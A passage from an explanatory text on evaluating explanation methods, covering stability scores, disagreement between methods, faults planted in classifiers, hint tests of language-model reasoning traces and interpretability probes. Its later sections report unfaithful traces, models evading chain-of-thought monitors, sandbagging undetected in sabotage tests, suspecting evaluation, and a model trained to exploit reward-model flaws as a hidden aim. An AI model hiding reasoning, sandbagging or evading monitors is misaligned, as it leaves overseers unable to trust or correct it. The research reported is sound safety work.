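An explanation that changes completely when someone adds invisible noise to the film is hard to use. The common measure of this is sensitivity, which is the largest change in the scores for any input within a small distance r of the original:

sensitivity = largest ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Lower sensitivity means a more stable explanation, but the lowest value isn't always the right one. The slope of the model 4x − 3x² is −2 at x = 1, −1.4 at x = 0.9 and −2.6 at x = 1.1. An explanation that gives the slope is correct at every point, but its sensitivity at x = 1 is 0.6 for r = 0.1 because the model is curved. Instability is better evidence of a faulty explanation when the model barely changes over the same range, which the tester has to check separately.

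Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, combine several kinds of stability in an Explanation Reliability Index. The name uses "reliability" for what is elsewhere called stability. They measure the average distance Δ between an explanation and the explanations after small changes, and convert it to

ERI = 1/(1 + Δ)

so that an explanation that never moves scores 1. Separate versions of the index cover noise in the input, duplicated features, retraining, changes in the data source and successive moments in a time series.

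On three of Sengupta and colleagues' data sets, which record brain signals, human movement and Norwegian electricity demand, Integrated Gradients had an average drift of almost exactly 1 under small noise. This corresponds to an index of about 0.5. With an image classifier, its index under noise was 0.99. But the maps mostly highlighted edges and the deletion test gave an erratic curve, so the researchers warn that the stable maps may not be accurate. They also advise against comparing the image figures directly with the others. The index depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten turns a drift of 0.1 into 1 and lowers the index from 0.91 to 0.5.

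The stability index does not measure whether the features an explanation selects are useful for prediction. In a comparison by Sengupta and colleagues, a constant explanation, identical for every input, got a perfect 1.0 for stability over time, but the features it selected were worthless for prediction. A gradient method scored only 0.21, yet a simple model using its top-ranked features explained 87% of the variation in the target. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that stability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. However, the gradient method was useful despite its low score, so it is doubtful that stability is even necessary.

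Some of the published figures should also be read with care. One explanation method has zero drift everywhere by construction. The entries for two statistical measures used as baselines aren't drifts. One figure for SHAP is negative, which the definition of drift doesn't allow. Random scores, which were very unstable under noise, had less drift over time than Integrated Gradients, SHAP or DeepLIFT on all three data sets. These oddities don't affect the argument about the constant explanation, but they leave little support for ranking the methods by the index.

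### Methods that disagree

Developers who run several explanation methods on the same case often get different answers. Rawal and colleagues give an example from a prediction of diabetes, where body mass index counts towards the diagnosis according to Integrated Gradients and against it according to SHAP. Krishna and colleagues named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement, used the answers to define measures of it, and found that popular methods often disagreed on these measures. In a further study, practitioners mostly settled such conflicts with rules of thumb.

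How much two explanations disagree depends on the measure. If one method ranks a, b and c as the top three features, in that order, and another ranks b, a and d, the two methods agree on two of the three features but give none of them the same rank.

- Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists, here 2/3.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and there are none, so it is 0.
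- Sign agreement counts only shared features whose scores have the same sign. If the methods agree on the sign of b but not of a, it is 1/3.

When the same measures score explanations against a known answer, such as the weights of a simple model, they can produce different rankings of explanation methods. Rawal and colleagues found significant disagreement among the measures on four data sets of loan, income and criminal justice records. They also object that measures of this kind ignore the size of the weights. With two positive weights, an explanation that ranks the features correctly gets a perfect score whether the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, even though only one feature matters in the first model and both matter in the second.

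The tests in this section measure different things, so different results aren't necessarily a defect. Accuracy and calibration also rank models differently, and both are useful. A developer has to decide what the explanation is for and choose the test to match. Disagreement is a problem when two tests are meant to measure the same thing. Rawal and colleagues argue that tests based on altered inputs can favour one method by design, because for certain choices of noise and distance, LIME's explanation gets the best possible score by definition. They also found that random explanations scored surprisingly well on two such tests. Their own test, AXE, could favour one method too, since someone could design a method that picks whichever features maximise the AXE score.

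Disagreement between methods may be harmless for a similar reason, since gradients and SHAP, for instance, measure different things. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, therefore compare only methods that have the same goal. Let A(z) and B(z) be two methods' explanations of the same case z, converted to a common format. The explanation is robust only if

distance(A(z), B(z)) < ε

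for a tolerance ε that depends on the use. The idea comes from science, where researchers trust a result more if they get it by several routes with different sources of error. Schuster and Boge quote the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies".

But methods can agree because they make the same mistake. Two methods that both trace edges will agree on every film, whatever the network does. Schuster and Boge therefore require each method, before it is compared with others, to give similar explanations for similar cases and models, and distinct explanations for distinct ones. A method that always gives the same explanation meets the first requirement but fails the second, as do methods whose edge-like maps persisted after Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation. Since different films can legitimately have the same explanation, Schuster and Boge also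 offer a weaker version of the second requirement, which allows very different cases to have matching explanations as long as this is rare.

They use published results to argue that popular methods fall short. In one experiment, adding a constant to the inputs changed several kinds of saliency map but not the network's predictions. In an example from Rudin, the maps for two very different predictions were nearly identical. They also interpret the randomisation results as showing that most saliency maps fail, which is too sweeping because plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed.

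The checks filter out some shared errors but not all. SHAP and LIME both typically fit a linear formula to the network's outputs on artificial inputs. If the network reacts unusually to grey patches, both methods can pick up the same false signal. That signal can still pass the checks, because it can vary from film to film and from network to network as they require. Agreement between SHAP and LIME is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between methods that work differently. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and they leave the question of how often explanations that meet their criteria are right to future experiments. Such experiments need models for which researchers already know what determines the outputs.

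## Experiments with faults planted in classifiers

Researchers can get a model with known behaviour by building a fault into it. For example, they can paste a hospital's marker onto every X-ray that shows pneumonia, give some training images the wrong labels, or overwrite part of a trained network with random numbers. They also train a network without the fault and test whether explanations help people tell the two apart.

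Planting a fault in a classifier is a more direct test of whether explanations can show reliability than a faithfulness score, which can be high whether the model is good or bad. The researchers know which network will fail and when, so they can evaluate explanations as doctors evaluate a diagnostic test, by counting how often people reject the faulty network and how often they wrongly reject the sound one.

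How often testers suspect sound networks matters as well as how often they suspect faulty ones. Suppose 10 networks out of 100 rely on a shortcut, and a tester using heatmaps suspects 80% of the faulty networks and 30% of the sound ones. She will suspect 8 faulty and 27 sound networks, so more than three quarters of her suspicions will be wrong.

### Four kinds of fault

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and used them to test feature attribution methods, including gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP.

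Researchers created a shortcut by pasting every bird in a set of bird and dog pictures onto a sky, and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified 97% of pictures of empty sky or bamboo as the animal paired with that background, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared heatmaps from 15 explanation methods with a mask that covered only the background, using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on a looser mask, but the researchers built that mask partly from each method's own heatmap of the empty background, which makes agreement easier. The two methods that scored below 0.1 on the first mask scored highest on the looser one.

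The heatmaps were less useful for the other faults:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. A mislabelled picture's heatmap looked much like the heatmap from a network that had learned the same picture with the right label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99), so developers are unlikely to find labelling errors this way.
- **Damaged weights.** The maps from Guided Backpropagation and several related methods barely changed, as in the earlier randomisation test.
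- **The wrong kind of input.** The researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, animals or general photographs. Plain gradient maps looked moderately similar to those from a network trained on clothing (0.57 to 0.70), although the two kinds of map ranked the pixels in practically unrelated orders.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Depending on the explanation method, the median rating was 4 or 3 for the sound model and 2 or 3 for the model with the background shortcut. Most participants noticed that the second model's heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected the models with other faults more firmly,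 mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people may rely less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about.

### Making sure the network uses the planted feature

A network trained on data with a planted shortcut may also use other features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the pictures of birds and dogs and found that it could classify them from either the animal alone or the background alone. A heatmap could therefore correctly highlight the dog and still score badly against the background mask.

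Their solution was to make the labels unpredictable without the planted feature. They took photographs of two similar bird species, kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, blur or colour shift, to every photograph that had one of the two new labels. A network that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

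which is 50% when r = 0.5. A network that gets 95% of 200 test photographs right must be using the artefact, because the chance of guessing that many is practically zero. A correct explanation should then put nearly all of its score in the part of the image where the artefact can appear.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way and examined the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods met the standard consistently. SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69% of its score in a region that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have put 40%. SHAP's map may still alert a tester to a watermark, but it would also strongly highlight parts of the bird that the network had no reason to use.

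### Confirming a suspicion and finding an unknown shortcut

In these computed tests the researchers knew where the fault was, but a developer who receives a finished network usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, which the network sorted into five age groups, this was the class of children just before puberty.

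To check that a network had learned the fault, they added the tag to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured the share it then assigned to the tagged class. They called a network faulty if this share was above 85% and sound if it was below 10% for every class and every planted signal.

A developer could discover the tag by seeing the heatmap highlight it on a tagged film, or by noticing something odd in the heatmaps of ordinary films. The table gives average similarity scores for hand X-rays. The "tag-only map" is what a correct heatmap would look like if the network used only the tag.

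| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged films, with the tag-only map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged films, with the tag-only map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty network with sound network, on untagged films | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the tag was on the film, the faulty network's heatmaps highlighted it, but so did the sound network's, only somewhat less. With the dog photographs, the sound network's gradient map resembled the tag-only map more closely than the faulty network's did (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. These figures are similarity scores, so they don't show how often a developer would wrongly reject a sound network. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative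 Feature Importance*, also found that some methods are more likely than others to highlight features that matter less to the model.

On untagged films, three of the four methods gave considerably different maps for the two networks. But a developer normally has only one network, so she can't make this comparison, and a slightly unusual map of a hand wouldn't lead her to suspect a hospital tag. The blur was hard to detect even in blurred images, where similarity to the correct map was only 0.13 to 0.21. The size of that failure is uncertain, because another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

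Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. With TCAV, a user supplies example images of a concept, such as films with hospital tags, and TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to that concept. When the researchers supplied examples, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised no false alarm for the sound networks. Its scores for anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, didn't differ significantly between sound and faulty networks, so a radiologist who tested only those would have had no hint of the tag. A related program proposes concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples. The second kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. Tagged films rose in the ranking for the faulty network, but a developer would have to choose a tagged film to explain and then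 notice what the top-ranked films had in common.

The researchers then showed dog classifiers to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw only predictions, while others also saw explanations. Without a warning, the median rating for faulty models was 4 out of 5 with predictions alone and 3 with each kind of explanation, so explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models. With a warning, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV. It stayed at 3 with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image.

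### Information that people cannot see

The explanations may contain more information than people can extract. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judge with a second classifier. For each planted artefact (a small square, a stripe or noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple pictures of shapes. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then had to identify the rest as faulty or sound. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

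With Integrated Gradients, it was right about 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and at least 98% of the time on the other. On the easier set, it was just as accurate on pictures that had no artefact and belonged to classes unrelated to the shortcut. People could see no obvious sign of the fault in the heatmaps for those pictures.

Cardozo and colleagues' classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same artefact it had to detect, although they present this as detection of unknown shortcuts. A developer who could supply those examples would already know what to test for. The experiment would be more relevant to her if a classifier trained on squares and stripes could recognise networks that relied on a kind of artefact it had never seen.

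### A cough in happy speech

An experiment with sound recordings gave a more encouraging result. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added a cough to every "happy" clip in a collection of emotional speech. The network's AUC for recognising happy clips rose from 0.76 to 0.94. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen happy clip a higher score than a randomly chosen clip of another emotion.

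Their explanation method works much like LIME, but it silences random stretches of a clip and estimates how much each tenth of a second mattered. They also used AUC to score the explanations. The average was 0.92, which means a piece of the clip that contained the cough ranked above a piece that didn't about 92% of the time.

The cough was audible, and the researchers knew where it was. They argue that the explanations would also have exposed the problem to someone who didn't know about it. This is plausible, because most listeners would recognise a cough and realise it has nothing to do with happiness, but they didn't test it with listeners. In their one published comparison, a network trained on clips without added coughs also gave the cough some importance. An average score for that network would show how much of the 0.92 is due to the shortcut.

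The experiments also give reason to doubt that faithfulness scores identify the best method for finding faults. In a drum-beat counting task, SHAP ranked first on a deletion-style score but last in a comparison with the known positions of the beats. By contrast, *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) describes new faithfulness tests whose results agreed with a test on an image classifier with a planted shortcut. A developer can't assume that either result will hold for her own task and score.

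### Measuring the fault directly

The researchers mostly confirmed the planted faults by simpler means. They tested the bird and dog network on empty backgrounds and added hospital tags to untagged films. If a tester adds the tag to 20 films that a network has placed in other classes, a network that counts as faulty in the 2022 study should switch to the tagged class on about 17 or more of them, and a sound one on about two at most. That difference is much clearer than the one between similarity scores of 0.65 and 0.56. Zhou and colleagues also suggest comparing predictions with and without an artefact if the tester knows about it in advance. A heatmap adds little once someone suspects a visible shortcut that is easy to add or remove.

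Subgroup tests don't need altered images, but they need enough cases that break the pattern. If the marker matches the diagnosis in 98% of 200 validation films (films kept back for choosing between versions of a network), only four films break the pattern, and one extra error changes the measured accuracy on those four by 25 percentage points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recreated this difficulty by planting very strong shortcuts in small image data sets, including the validation images. With so few exceptions, validation results were unreliable for choosing between models or settings.

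Explanations could help by finding the subgroups. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, a program that groups images with similar heatmaps so a person can label a whole group at once. The researchers knew the planted shortcuts, but SpRAy had to search for the affected groups. It had trouble with complex features and very small groups, where automatic labelling would be most useful.

Explanations did better at repairing faults, where methods based on them generally improved performance more than the other methods compared. The most consistent method generates counterfactual images and adds them to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the label. These results are a good reason to use explanations during development, but the evidence that a repair worked was still the network's performance on images where the shortcut no longer helped.

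### Searching for shortcuts that nobody planted

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) search for natural shortcuts in text classifiers without using heatmaps. In their main task, a classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. People who write contradictory sentences for such data sets tend to use words like "never", so a classifier can guess "contradiction" from the word alone.

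UNMASK works in several steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short piece of code that checks whether a text has the pattern.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A subgroup test looks at examples that have the pattern but a different correct label. If the classifier predicts the pattern's usual label more often there than when the pattern is absent, it may be relying on the pattern.
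4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, and the program measures how far the classifier's probability for the usual label falls.

The researchers applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two widely studied language models they had trained for the task. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical test, the rewriting test confirmed nine for BERT but only six for RoBERTa. One pattern was strongly associated with contradiction in the data, but neither model relied on it. Examining the data alone would therefore have produced false alarms and missed the difference between the models.

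Ravuru and Srivastava checked for false alarms using film reviews, where words of praise are a legitimate sign of a positive review. Removing the patterns had no significant effect in any of the 13 cases they could test. This is reassuring but limited, since they used one training run of one type of model. The rewritten reviews were also supposed to keep their sentiment, so although the classifier didn't depend on those particular words, it may still have relied on other sentiment words.

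The patterns also helped correct the classifiers. On a test designed so that words shared between the sentences mislead the classifier, the best method raised BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65%. In a toxic comment detection task, the patterns replaced hand-made subgroup labels. Accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup rose from 59% to 72%, comparable to the 70% that other researchers had reported with hand-made labels.

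In UNMASK, the language model's suggestions serve the purpose intended for heatmaps, and the evidence comes from subgroups and altered inputs. The method can only find patterns that someone could write as a short check on the text, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. It also removes patterns together when they occur in the same example, so it can overstate the effect of each one. In a sample of 100 rewritten examples, 94 kept their correct label.

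### How natural faults may differ

Planted faults can't show how well explanations reveal faults that arise naturally. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from such experiments might not transfer to real use. Researchers usually plant one strong signal and make sure the network learns it. The 2022 study of X-rays and dogs left out networks whose predictions the tag swayed between 10% and 85% of the time. A real network could easily fall in that range and combine a weak shortcut with signs of disease. Its heatmaps might then highlight the lungs on most films and the marker on a few.

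A planted tag is also small and easy to name. The diffuse hospital cue in Zech and colleagues' X-rays is more like the blur that was hard to detect with heatmaps. This suggests the experiments overstate how well explanations work. They could also understate it, because a radiologist who knows her hospital's equipment may recognise an artefact that would mean nothing to volunteers rating dog classifiers.

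UNMASK avoids part of the problem because nobody planted its shortcuts. But Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa partly because earlier work had already shown which shortcuts each uses, so they partly knew what to look for. To measure how often explanations expose natural faults, researchers would need to collect ordinary networks and record people's judgements of their explanations before anyone knew which networks would fail in use.

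## Experiments on language models' stated reasons and internal workings

Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model can write down its reasons, but these may leave out what produced the answer. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity, which does produce the answer but consists of thousands of numbers they have to interpret. They test the two kinds of explanation separately because each can fail in different ways.

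### Hints that change the answer

The best-known test of a reasoning trace plants an influence on the answer, much as other researchers planted tags in X-rays:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
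4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The result is usually a percentage:

acknowledgement rate = (switches with an acknowledgement) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added suggested answers or ordered the options in patterns that pointed to an answer. These cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used hints to test two models trained to write long reasoning traces before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In another experiment they rewarded models during training for choosing the wrong answers that the hints favoured. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.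 *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, adds that the traces often gave false arguments for the chosen answers instead.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to suggest diagnoses, and a referral letter says "probably pneumonia". If that remark decides the model's answer but the trace discusses only the patient's symptoms, a doctor will mistake a repeat of the referral's diagnosis for an independent second opinion. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, the trace would not acknowledge the remark in 75 of every 100 answers it changed.

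Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the number of parameters a model used explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, changes to the model since the earlier study and a broader definition of acknowledgement could all have contributed to the increase.

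The definition matters a great deal. Young scored the same traces in two ways. First, a Claude model judged whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. Second, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and counted any match as an acknowledgement, and a panel of three models judged the remaining traces.

| Hint | Claude judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
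| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap between the phrase search and the judge is largest when the hint is a professor's opinion. A trace can include the opinion, a statement that the model is working the problem out independently, and then the professor's answer. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge may not. The ranking of models also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the phrase search and seventh with the Claude judge. A model's acknowledgement rate therefore means little unless the researchers also report which hints they used and how they judged the traces.

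Users often see only the final answer, which is less informative than the trace. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of traces and about 28.6% of answers mentioned the hint. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its traces and none of its answers.

Models can also change their answers by chance, and a test that runs each question only once will count some of those changes as effects of the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly and hints that suggest a wrong answer. A model is unlikely to give that specific wrong answer to an open-ended question by chance.

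### What an unmentioned hint shows

A model's written steps can contribute to its answer even when they don't acknowledge a hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes several ways a hint could work. It might produce an argument so bad that the same model would reject it without the hint, or it might slightly bias many steps, so that no single sentence looks wrong. In the second case, the steps do lead to the answer, even though the hint influenced them. Exame reports on a 2026 paper by Zaman and Srivastava that supports this possibility. For some models, more than half of the traces that had failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

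There is also direct evidence that traces affect answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on requests for which each model included a particular element in over 99% of its responses. The study then inserted text into the trace that steered the model away from that element. DeepSeek-R1 included the element in about 26% of cases when the inserted text was extreme and 44% when it was plausible. The Qwen models included it in fewer than 15% of cases.

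A trace can therefore influence the answer and still omit something else that influenced it. If a doctor wants to know whether the remark in the referral letter affected the diagnosis, its absence from the trace is poor evidence that it didn't. As with the marker on the X-ray, she can test this directly by deleting the remark and running the model again.

### Explanations that help predict answers

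In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that hint tests reveal only failures and will stop working as models become harder to mislead. The hints in Young's experiment changed the answer in about a third of the runs, so hint tests still worked on the models he tested. But a model that ignored every hint would have no acknowledgement rate, so the test couldn't show whether its explanations were good or bad.

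Their alternative assumes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior in similar cases. Suppose a language model classifies a 65-year-old patient as having heart disease, and its explanation is that age was decisive. An observer can then guess that the answer may change for an otherwise identical 45-year-old.

The researchers took cases from seven data sets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and paired each with a real case that differed in at most two features. Five other language models, as observers, predicted the model's answer to the second case. Each observer predicted once after seeing only the first case and the model's answer to it, and once after also seeing the model's explanation. The prediction made without the explanation serves as a baseline, because similar cases often get the same answer and an observer could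 do quite well without any explanation.

The measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. In the experiment, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across 18 models, which corresponds to 3.8 to 10.8 extra correct predictions per 100. The conclusion also held when the researchers used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for the user.

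Those gains alone don't show that a model has special knowledge of its own reasons. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and by about two to three percentage points for the four other families. These differences were statistically clear, and they are the best evidence in the study that a model's own explanation contains information that other models lack. But explanations from other models still provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so most of it probably comes from general knowledge, shared across models, of what tends to drive such decisions.

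Some explanations made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose to let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid taking action. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the four men. Its explanation sounded reasonable but left out the sex of the people, which evidently affected its choice.

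Explanations were least informative for the moral dilemmas (NSG of 6.0%) and most informative for diabetes (42.8%). Part of the shortfall arises because models sometimes answer the same question differently, which no explanation could fix. For Qwen3-32B, the NSG with explanations was 35.6%, but even an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached only 77.8%.

NSG measures how well observers predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that diagnosed heart disease from an irrelevant fact, such as the day of the week a patient was born, would score very well if its explanations said so. The experiment also tests only cases that closely resemble the original, while a hospital using the model would need to know how it handles patients who differ in many ways at once. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average score may not be enough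 for safety-critical uses, and that their models had no evident incentive to conceal anything.

### Reading traces to catch misbehaviour

Safety teams use traces for a narrower purpose. They read them, usually with the help of another model, for signs that an AI agent (a model that can act, for example by running code) is cheating or exceeding its instructions. A trace may contain a plan to cheat even if it omits much of what influenced the agent. Young reports that Baker and colleagues argued on these grounds that traces can be informative for monitoring even when they are unfaithful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise held that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

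Since then the traces of OpenAI's leading models have become less useful for this purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its trace and better able to control the trace's contents. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding reasoning in ordinary-looking text. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* adds that Astra sometimes wrote much less when told that someone was monitoring its trace.

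Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they measure its ability to do so rather than how often it does. In other tests Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But a clean trace becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour as a model gets better at keeping incriminating material out of it, even if the model's behaviour has improved.

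The trend seems to have continued in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. The same month, Inc. Russia described an OpenAI study of the models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The study found that newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps, partly because of their design and training and partly because developers want to save computation. A smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a larger one with a short trace and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. The study also found that in some tests, models that were better at controlling their traces were no better at evading monitors, which qualifies the earlier concern about control.

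Even an informative trace can mislead its reader. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19% of the records that contained violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full traces. One possible explanation is that the traces contained plausible justifications, which would mislead in the same way as a heatmap that wrongly highlights the lungs. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI published neither the number of records nor a reason for the result, so the figures don't establish a general rule. In other experiments that Exame mentions, traces helped monitors catch problems they missed when they saw only the actions.

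Exame describes another OpenAI study, in which six models wrote in their traces that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, good results in that test may not carry over to real use. The figures don't show that the models did behave differently, and they count only suspicions the models put into words. Still, outputs alone might never have revealed this difference between the test and real use.

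OpenAI concludes from its September findings that developers need ways to check models that don't depend on the trace. The main candidate is examining the model's internal activity.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe looks for one known concept in them. Researchers collect texts with and without the concept, record the activations a, and fit weights w and a constant b so that the score

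w·a + b

is high when the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁ to d_M, with more entries than there are activations, and approximates each list of activations with only a few of them:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Most of the amounts f are zero for any given text. Researchers read the texts for which an entry is active and give the entry a name, such as "medical advice". They hope the dictionary will reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

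In 2025 two teams compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary methods on practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested how well each method detected concepts under difficult conditions, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Classifiers built on autoencoders did better on some data sets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve the results. A Google DeepMind team trained detectors for harmful requests and also tested them on kinds of request absent from training. Simple linear probes were almost perfect, while detectors built on a few autoencoder entries did worse, particularly on the new kinds of request. The team later made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

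These tasks suit probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. An autoencoder would be most useful for finding something like the hospital's marker before anyone suspects it. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a similar task, detecting misleading correlations in data. Autoencoders looked promising at first, but simpler methods achieved similar results. This weakens the case for autoencoders as a search tool but doesn't rule it out, because a known correlation in a data set is easier to find than an unknown fault in a model.

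The names that researchers give to dictionary entries may also not fit when the model processes other kinds of text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used chat conversations to identify an entry for refusing requests. The entry didn't generalise when they gave the same model ordinary web text. Someone who relied on it to monitor refusals outside chat would be using it on text for which nobody had validated it.

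A probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but the model may not use that information. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means changing the activations in the direction of the concept and seeing whether the output changes. Lee and colleagues point out that steering can work on some inputs and fail or have side effects on others. A probe that detected harmful requests perfectly would be useful for flagging them, but it wouldn't show how well the model answers harmless ones.

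### Searching a model for a hidden aim

Experiments in which researchers give a model a hidden aim come closer to what an inspector would have to do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an aim it didn't disclose, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. They first trained the model on documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of habits.

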